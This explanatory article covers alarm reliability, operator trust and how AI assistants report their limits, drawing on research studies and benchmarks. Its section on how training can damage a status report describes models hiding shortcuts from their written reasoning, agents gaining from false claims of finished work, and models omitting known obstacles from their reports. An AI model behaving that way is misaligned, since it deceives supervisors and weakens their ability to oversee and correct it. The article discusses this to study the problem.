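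In Meyer's analysis, a rational operator's compliance with warnings depends only on the positive predictive value, which is the chance that something is wrong when there is a warning (12/20, or 60%, in the cost example). Reliance on silence depends only on the negative predictive value, which is the chance that nothing is wrong when there is no warning (72/80, or 90%). More false alarms should therefore make operators slower to act on warnings without making them watch the machine more closely when it is silent.

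Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that both values also depend on how common the fault is. If the machine in the example were degraded only 1% of the time, the same report would flag 105 cases in every 1,000, and the machine would be degraded in only 6 of them. The positive predictive value would fall from 60% to about 6%. The machine would be wrong in under 3% of flagged cases, so an operator would be right to ignore every warning.

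### The cry-wolf effect

Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied how false alarms weaken the effect of later warnings. In one version of the experiment, people faced an electric shock preceded by three successive warnings. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz examined how false alarms affected people's fear and their protective actions, and treated the two as separable. According to Manzey and colleagues, this is one of several studies in which people who had experienced many false alarms responded slowly to later alarms or ignored them.

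People who partly lose faith in an alarm tend to respond to some warnings and not others. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students other tasks while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is known as probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task made only a modest difference.

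Probability matching is usually a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an operator who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). In the cost example, an operator who checked 60% of the flagged cases because 60% of the flags are right would raise the total from 51.2 to 57.9.

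Operators do better when they can check whether a warning is true. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, varying the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. When participants could not verify the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left many unanswered. Giving them access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect. Making the data harder to check did not change the result, but adding another task did. Operators may therefore keep responding to status reports that prompt them to check, despite a fair number of false alarms, as long as they have data to look at and time to do so.

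Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. The magazine Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where a siren had gone off falsely so many times that one resident said she no longer trusted it and would wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual rate of false tornado warnings in a county in the southeastern United States did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the false alarm rate were also unrelated to the actual rate, and they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People may get little feedback on tornado warnings, unlike an operator who re-inspects each flagged part and finds out at once whether the flag was correct. They can mistake a tornado that misses their street for a false alarm, and they may not notice one that forms out of sight.

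### What each error does to attention

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked while flying a simulated drone. The pilots had to navigate, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for system failures. Three of the four groups had sound alerts for the failures. One group's alerts were perfect. Over ten failures, the second group's alerts had three false alarms and one miss, and the third group's had one false alarm and three misses. The pilots knew which error to expect.

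| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before first look, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay starts at the alert, or at the failure for the group without alerts. Pilots whose alerts missed some failures checked the gauges more when there was no alert, but responded to alerts as fast as pilots with perfect alerts. Pilots who had heard false alarms took about four times as long to look at the gauges after an alert, and then seem to have spent several more seconds examining them before responding. When busy, both groups with flawed alerts detected fewer failures than the pilots without alerts.

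One result does not fit Meyer's analysis. The alerts that were mostly false alarms seldom missed a failure, so pilots who had them didn't need to check the gauges when the alerts were silent. Yet these pilots looked at the gauges about as much as pilots without alerts did.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with a much sharper contrast in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group's alarm caught all of them but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures. In the first group, silence was always right and an alarm was right 56% of the time. In the second, these figures were reversed.

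The misses affected only how much students relied on the alarm's silence. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about the same as the 0.41 seconds of students with a perfect one. False alarms affected both reliance on silence and responses to the alarm. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond. While it was silent, they also tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they were watching a gauge they didn't need to watch.

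Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happens because false alarms are easy to notice, while a miss may go unnoticed until later, if at all. People may then conclude that the whole alarm is bad instead of working out which of its outputs is at fault. But Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, found a similar asymmetry after making the two errors equally visible. Their 60 students searched blurred images for a digit, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it. When 95% of red cues were right, students gave weight to the green ones. When only 75% of red cues were right, they gave green cues no measurable weight, although green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how far students complied with the red ones.

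Other experiments have found the neater pattern that Meyer's analysis predicts. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), a study of 88 people flying a simulated aircraft, found that false alarms affected compliance but not reliance on silence. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision warning aid, again making misses and false alarms equally noticeable. People complied more when the aid was prone to misses and relied more on its silence when it was prone to false alarms.

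Both kinds of error, however, lowered their trust ratings by a similar amount. According to Yamani, who worked on the experiment, the flawed aids were right 70% of the time, and trust grew during the session only among people with a perfect aid. Yamani also calls error rates of around 30% unrealistically high, a criticism that applies to most of these experiments.

It remains unclear when false alarms make operators less likely to rely on the absence of an alarm. If this led the operator in the cost example to check half the unflagged cases as well as every flagged one, the total cost would rise from 51.2 to 75.6, which is more than the 68 for having no report and checking nothing.

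### Learning to read a biased report

A machine that reports its confidence as a number can also overstate or understate it to varying degrees. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, note that neural networks and language models are particularly prone to overconfidence, and test whether people can learn to correct for such a bias.

The study's 200 online participants each completed 50 trials. In each one, they watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour an AI judged to be more numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They decided whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. There were equal numbers of each colour, so looking at the dots didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every answer was no better than guessing. Participants could do well only by working out what the confidence figure meant.

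Each participant saw one of four patterns. For each pattern, the table gives how often participants judged the AI correctly and a typical confidence figure, converted from the settings Li and Steyvers report.

| AI's confidence | When right | When wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
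| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to read the overconfident and underconfident AIs as well as the standard one. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. An ideal reader who knew the pattern would have been right 97% of the time in all four conditions, so there was still room to improve.

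The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw it failed to get above 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. If those people were right about half the time, the rest must have averaged roughly 84%, close to the other groups. People could therefore learn the reversed figures almost as well as the others, but many never discovered the rule.

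Li and Steyvers fitted a model that describes how people turned the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it was right:

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is their sensitivity to the confidence figure. A person who took the figure at face value would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, and one who ignored it would have *w* = 0. After each trial, *b* and *w* change in proportion to the difference between *v* and the outcome, as in the delta rule for estimates of reliability.

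People using the overconfident AI learned to trust it less overall and to pay more attention to its stated confidence, although nobody had told them about the bias. Average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. At the start, when the stated confidence was 50%, people expected a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end they expected about 13%, and when the stated confidence was 90% they were almost certain it was right. Their judgments had improved in resolution as well as calibration.

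To use the reversed AI well, people needed a negative sensitivity to its confidence. Sensitivity reached −2.15 among those who learned the pattern and 0.01 among those who did not. Both groups initially expected high confidence to be a good sign. The second group seems to have given up that belief without replacing it, and so ignored a figure that would have been very informative if they had treated high confidence as a bad sign.

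These conditions favoured learning, because the figures separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well and feedback was immediate. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent. But the experiment took about nine minutes and the bonus for perfect answers was 50 cents, so people with more time and more at stake might do better with a reversed report.

### When the bias keeps changing

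Each of the four AIs kept the same pattern throughout the experiment, so the results show that people can correct a consistent bias in a report, at least when higher confidence still means a better chance of being right. The experiment did not test inconsistent reports, but we can calculate the best that any reader could do with one.

Suppose the AI switches at random between the overconfident and underconfident patterns from one trial to the next. A stated confidence near 88% still means that the answer is right, and one near 12% that it is wrong. But a figure near 50% may accompany either a wrong answer from the overconfident pattern or a right answer from the underconfident one. The reader can only guess in these cases, which make up half of all answers, so the best possible accuracy falls from 97% to about 75%. If the AI instead switches at random between the standard and reversed patterns,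 every figure is equally likely to accompany a right or a wrong answer, and the best possible accuracy is 50%.

In both cases, a reader who knew which pattern applied to each trial could get back to 97%. The reader of an inconsistent report is thus in the same position as the operator of a machine that fails intermittently, and needs a second status report to know when to believe the first. If the pattern changed only every few hundred trials, people could probably relearn it each time, but with a lag, as when a machine's reliability changes.

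The distinction between constant and variable error also applies to a warning lamp. Suppose the lamp at station A always lights ten minutes after the lens fogs. An operator who knows this can re-inspect the parts from the previous ten minutes. If the delay varies between nothing and half an hour, the operator must either re-inspect the previous half hour's parts every time or let some errors through. The constant delay does little lasting harm because operators can correct for it, as they can in principle for a pump's constant error.

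However, operators can correct for a consistent bias in a report only if the report still changes when the machine's condition does. A lamp with a burned-out bulb is consistent, but it stays dark whatever the machine's condition, so experience won't help an operator read it.

### Faults that also disable the diagnosis

The cost example assumed that the report was equally likely to miss any degraded case. In practice, the report may be more likely to miss a serious fault, because such a fault can damage the sensors or software that the machine uses to assess itself. On flight 447, for example, the stall warning cut out during the stall.

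Suppose that 12 of the 20 degraded cases are mild, with an error rate of 20%, and the other 8 are severe, with an error rate of 45%. The average is still 30%. The report flags all the mild cases and none of the severe ones, so it still catches 60% of degraded cases, and it wrongly flags 8 normal ones as before. But the operator's 20 checks find 2.48 errors instead of 3.68. The total cost rises from 51.2 to 63.2, which is little better than having no report, and the hidden error rate rises from 3.9% to 5.4%. A data sheet that listed only the share of degraded periods detected would not show this difference.

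Experience with the report can make this worse. An operator may have learned over many months exactly how to interpret a machine's confidence figures. If a fault corrupts the machine's input and the machine still calculates confidence as though the input were sound, that interpretation no longer applies. The operator can discover this only by comparing the machine's verdicts with the truth.

One partial remedy is to reverse the signal, so that a lamp stays lit only while the machine keeps passing its self-checks. The lamp then goes out if the bulb dies, a wire is cut or the diagnostic program crashes, and the operator knows to investigate. But the lamp stays lit if the machine passes its self-checks on false data, as the altimeter on flight 1951 would have done.

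Finding that kind of fault requires evidence from outside the machine's own diagnosis, such as a second sensor or a test with a known answer. The operator at an inspection station could occasionally send through five parts known to be scratched. A machine in the severe state, with a 45% error rate, would misjudge at least one of the five about 95% of the time. A machine in its normal state, with a 1% error rate, would do so about 5% of the time. The test does not depend on the lamp, but it shows the machine's condition only at the moment of testing, so it is much better at finding a lasting fault than an intermittent one.

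## AI assistants and agents that report their limits

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software. Users of both, like other operators, have to decide when to rely on the machine and when to check it, but a language model's limits are harder to report than a fault such as a fogged lens.

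A language model may answer one question correctly and the next one wrongly although nothing has broken, whereas a fogged lens affects every part that passes under it. Because the model's capability depends on the question, a useful status report has to come with each answer, or even each sentence. Without such reports, users would have to learn for themselves which questions to doubt. Bansal and colleagues found that people do this best when the machine's errors are simple to describe, and a language model's errors often aren't.

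The status report also comes from the model itself. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three common ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence, calculate a figure from the probabilities of the words it chose, or ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree. None of these methods uses a separate sensor, so a model that has learned something false may state it with high confidence, give its words high probabilities and repeat it every time.

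Users often can't check the answer either. An operator can look at a metal part again and see the scratch, but people usually ask a medical question because they don't know the answer, and a web search may not give them a clear one. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues described checking carefully online and feeling very confident, but got only half of the yes-or-no questions right.

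### Uncertainty shown in more or less detail

In that experiment, 192 people each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from answers that the language model GPT-4o mini had written beforehand. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the model's answer or search the web before choosing yes or no. One group of 48 saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a bar with one figure for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

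| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One figure for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A figure for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

A display that improved resolution would widen the gap between how often people agree with right answers and how often they agree with wrong ones. The gap was 31 percentage points without a display, and no display widened it appreciably. The displays also didn't significantly change how many questions people got right.

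The displays changed behaviour in other ways. Word shading raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The diagram made people check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Yet they agreed with the model no more often, and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. If so, the diagram made them feel they had examined the answer but gave them no new evidence about whether it was true.

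Another problem with word shading is that it shows the model's uncertainty about which word to write. The researchers calculated each word's probability as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its parts. A word in three parts with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 90% comes out at about 74%, so the display shows it as 26% uncertain. A model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" would give each about 50%, and the display would shade a word that nobody has reason to doubt.

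The experiment is weak evidence about accurate status reports, because the researchers deliberately did not correct the model's confidence figures, and such figures tend to be overconfident. Some participants noticed that the stated certainty did not match the quality of the answers. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, who did benefit from a confidence display, had a better one. Besides differing in detail, the three displays used different pictures and different methods of estimating uncertainty.

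Wording can matter as well. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model's wrong answers misled people less when they began with "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect.

### Limits explained before use

Chatbots usually carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. A more specific notice might help users more. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested one with 418 people in the UK, using an image classifier that judges whether a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The result therefore applies to language models only by analogy. But the participants had much in common with chatbot users, because they were not doctors and could not tell from the picture whether the classifier was right.

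Everyone saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. One group started without seeing any example predictions. Three groups first saw two examples each, either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group first saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the prediction.

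The group that learned about this weakness differed significantly from the group without examples in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the machine's performance, but only on three of the six performance measures. Ventura and colleagues found no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. They also found no significant difference between the group that learned about the weakness and the group that saw the same kinds of examples without learning about it, which is the fairest comparison. Whether the examples made the machine look confident or unconfident made no difference.

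This is less surprising because people learned from the notice that the machine was sensitive to small changes in an image, but not which of the 15 predictions such a change would have reversed. It was like telling the operator at station A that lenses sometimes fog. The reliability score might have helped with individual cases, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show its effect.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, in which nobody learned the right answers. The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. For trust in individual predictions, the set explained about 31% and the introduction a further 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the machine's performance, but part of the effect may be arithmetic. If everyone rates their trust at 70%, people whose machine was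 right 70% of the time will look perfectly calibrated and people whose machine was right 90% of the time will be 20 points off, even if neither group noticed anything. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

### Deciding when to let an AI answer

Experts who see the results of their decisions do better. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, worked with 16 AI agents. Each team chose two agents per game, knowing them only by nicknames.

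Some questions went to the first player to buzz, human or AI. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut all its members out of the question. Before any of these questions, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. A team that left an agent on was delegating to it without seeing its answer. In one game, an agent buzzed in after a few words of the question and answered "Willy Wonka" with a stated confidence of 90%. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once.

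An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more on topics that were hard for them, such as music. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. Only 9% of the muting decisions came at the ideal moment, and 73% came too late. But the ideal assumes perfect foresight, so a team that has to learn from an agent's errors will always be somewhat late.

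On other questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw the two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players alone were right 43% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time. Players and agents together reached 82%, more than the 78% they would have scored by always picking a correct agent when there was one.

Teams rarely revised their answers because of the agents' confidence figures. Gor and colleagues had an experienced trivia player watch recordings and note the reason for each revision. The reason was agreement between the agents in 55% of cases, the team's own knowledge in 35%, and confidence figures in only 2%. Teams that followed the confidence figures were right about half the time. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent wrongly answered carbon with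 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

Different developers had built the agents, and a figure of 93% from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. Each person in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to read a single machine, but the trivia players had to compare two, and the pair could change from one game to the next.

Agreement between agents was more useful, but it could also mislead. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. When one agent repeated the team's mistake and the other was correct, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Two agents may have learned the same error from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, like the matching positions on the Royal Majesty.

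When the agents disagreed, teams learned to pick the right one more often, going from 27% of the time early on to 75% by the end. The teams were skilled volunteers who got quick feedback, and Gor and colleagues observed their choices but did not randomly vary the confidence figures or explanations. Explanations that quoted the question may have persuaded teams because of the quote itself, or because agents tended to quote questions they understood.

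### A warning that hardly ever changed anyone's mind

In the study *CRiDiT*, fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while an observer sometimes secretly made its responses worse or better. After each response, participants accepted or rejected it and rated the chatbot's reliability and predictability. The software used these answers to estimate their trust and compared the estimate with a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness. When estimated trust was too high for that score, the screen showed a reminder to verify the output because the system could make mistakes.

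By itself, the reminder left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of the 26 occasions when trust was too high. Similarly, trust did not change on 16 of the 25 occasions when the chatbot got worse. The reminder used the same words whatever had gone wrong, so participants could not tell from it which part of the response to examine. The system also sent messages often. On 103 of the 144 recorded steps, the gap between the two estimates was large enough to call for either this reminder or a message encouraging people to rely on the chatbot more.

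When the observer also altered the chatbot's response, such as by having it correct a flaw or explain itself, trust changed on 19 of 21 occasions. It rose on 14 and fell on 5. It may have fallen because some corrections revealed errors that participants had missed. These results suggest that specific information affects trust more than a general caution does, but the observer chose when to intervene instead of doing so at random. Eight of the 21 interventions came soon after trust had fallen, and it might have recovered without them.

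The sample is too small to say how often people in general ignore such warnings. The trustworthiness score was also based on the observer's judgement of each flaw, not on a measurement of the response's quality, so some of the changes that participants ignored may have been too slight to matter. The chatbot's score changed before participants had seen the response, so some of the apparent overtrust was due only to this timing.

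### How often models guess

The simplest way for a model to report a limit is to decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this when they should. It tests factual knowledge in subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share it got wrong, as opposed to answering partially or not at all. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but "guessing rate" is a plainer name.

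In autumn 2026, the rate among leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%.

A low rate does not mean that a model knows more. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate counts the model's misses, where it should have declined and didn't, but not its false alarms, where it declined a question it could have answered. To compare models we also need their accuracy, which we can work out from the firm's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If *a* is the share of right answers, *h* the guessing rate and *s* the net score as a fraction, then

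*s* = *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), so *a* = (*s* + *h*)/(1 + *h*)

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, with about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, with about 65% right and about 17% wrong. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 79% for Opus. For every 100 questions, Opus gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. If declining to answer does no harm, Carbon is the better choice for a user who can't check the answers, unless a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

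These rates have changed quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a rate of 88% for Google's leading model in November 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rise to 59% may not mean it guesses more than its predecessor.

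People who learned to doubt one model's confident answers may therefore doubt the next model's too much.

### How training can damage a status report

Unlike a warning lamp, a language model learns partly from scores that developers give its output, so training can change how it reports its limits as well as how well it does its work.

Guessing shows how this happens. Suppose that a right answer scores 1 point in training, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the chance that a guess is right is *p*, guessing scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than nothing when

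*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

When a test has no penalty for wrong answers, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives this as a reason why ordinary accuracy tests push models, and the companies that build them, towards guessing. With a penalty of 1 point, as in the firm's own net score, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 4 points, the chance must be above 80%. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which varies between users.

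The same applies to an agent's account of its work. Suppose a finished task scores 1 point, an honest report of partial work scores 0.3, and a false claim to have finished scores 0 if graders catch it and 1 if they don't. Training then favours the false claim unless graders catch it more than 70% of the time. Training with graders who judge results well but detect concealment poorly could make an agent more capable and its reports less trustworthy.

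Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

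A supervisor who counted only how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. That count falls whether the model takes fewer shortcuts or mentions fewer of them, so the supervisor couldn't tell from it which had happened. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still penalise shortcuts, but they should judge them from the work itself, so that the model has no incentive to keep them out of its reasoning.

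Reports of finished work can similarly get worse from one version to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on its November 2026 models, which performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This finding does not show that training on the reports caused the change. Still, supervisors need status reports to include known obstacles. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed defects in code that passed its tests, so when an agent leaves out a problem it encountered, its supervisor may lose the best chance of finding it.

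### What developers' rules ask for

Three developers have published rules that bear on how a model should treat work it can't complete. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company's models should act and why, covers partial work most directly. Under it, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than hand over a worse result as though it were its best. The constitution also allows Claude to report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and describes this as better than getting around a safeguard.

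The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a similar purpose, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking corresponds to a penalty for wrong answers in the formula above, but does not set its size. An October 2026 revision made honesty and transparency one of the guidance's five underlying values.

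Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) puts human control above finishing the task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This removes one reason for a model to hide a failure. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

Written rules affect users only to the extent that training makes the models follow them. The guessing rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that both companies still need to improve this training for factual questions, although a test of recall does not measure how honestly an agent reports on a long task.

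### Faults in the service around the model

Even an honest model can't report a fault it has no information about. Users reach most chatbots and agents through remote servers, which can malfunction while the model itself stays the same. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September.

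One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed requests then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third sometimes made the servers select poorly among the possible next words.

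Users complained before Anthropic had found the causes. The company's tests had not shown the decline clearly, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different types of server. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so one person could have a lasting problem while a colleague had none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

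Such a fault is hard to find by testing. Suppose a company sends 1,000 test questions through its service, and the model normally gets 80% of them right. By chance alone, the score will typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points between tests. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if every affected answer is wrong. If a fault affects 16% of requests and doubles their error rate from 20% to 40%, the score falls by 3.2 points, which is noticeable but not conclusive from a single test.

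A notice from the provider would be the most useful status report, but the provider has to discover the fault first. In the meantime, users can send questions with known answers, much as the operator of an inspection machine can send through parts with known scratches. Users could need dozens of questions to detect even a doubled error rate. The questions would also have to go to the same servers as their real work, and users can't normally see which servers those are.
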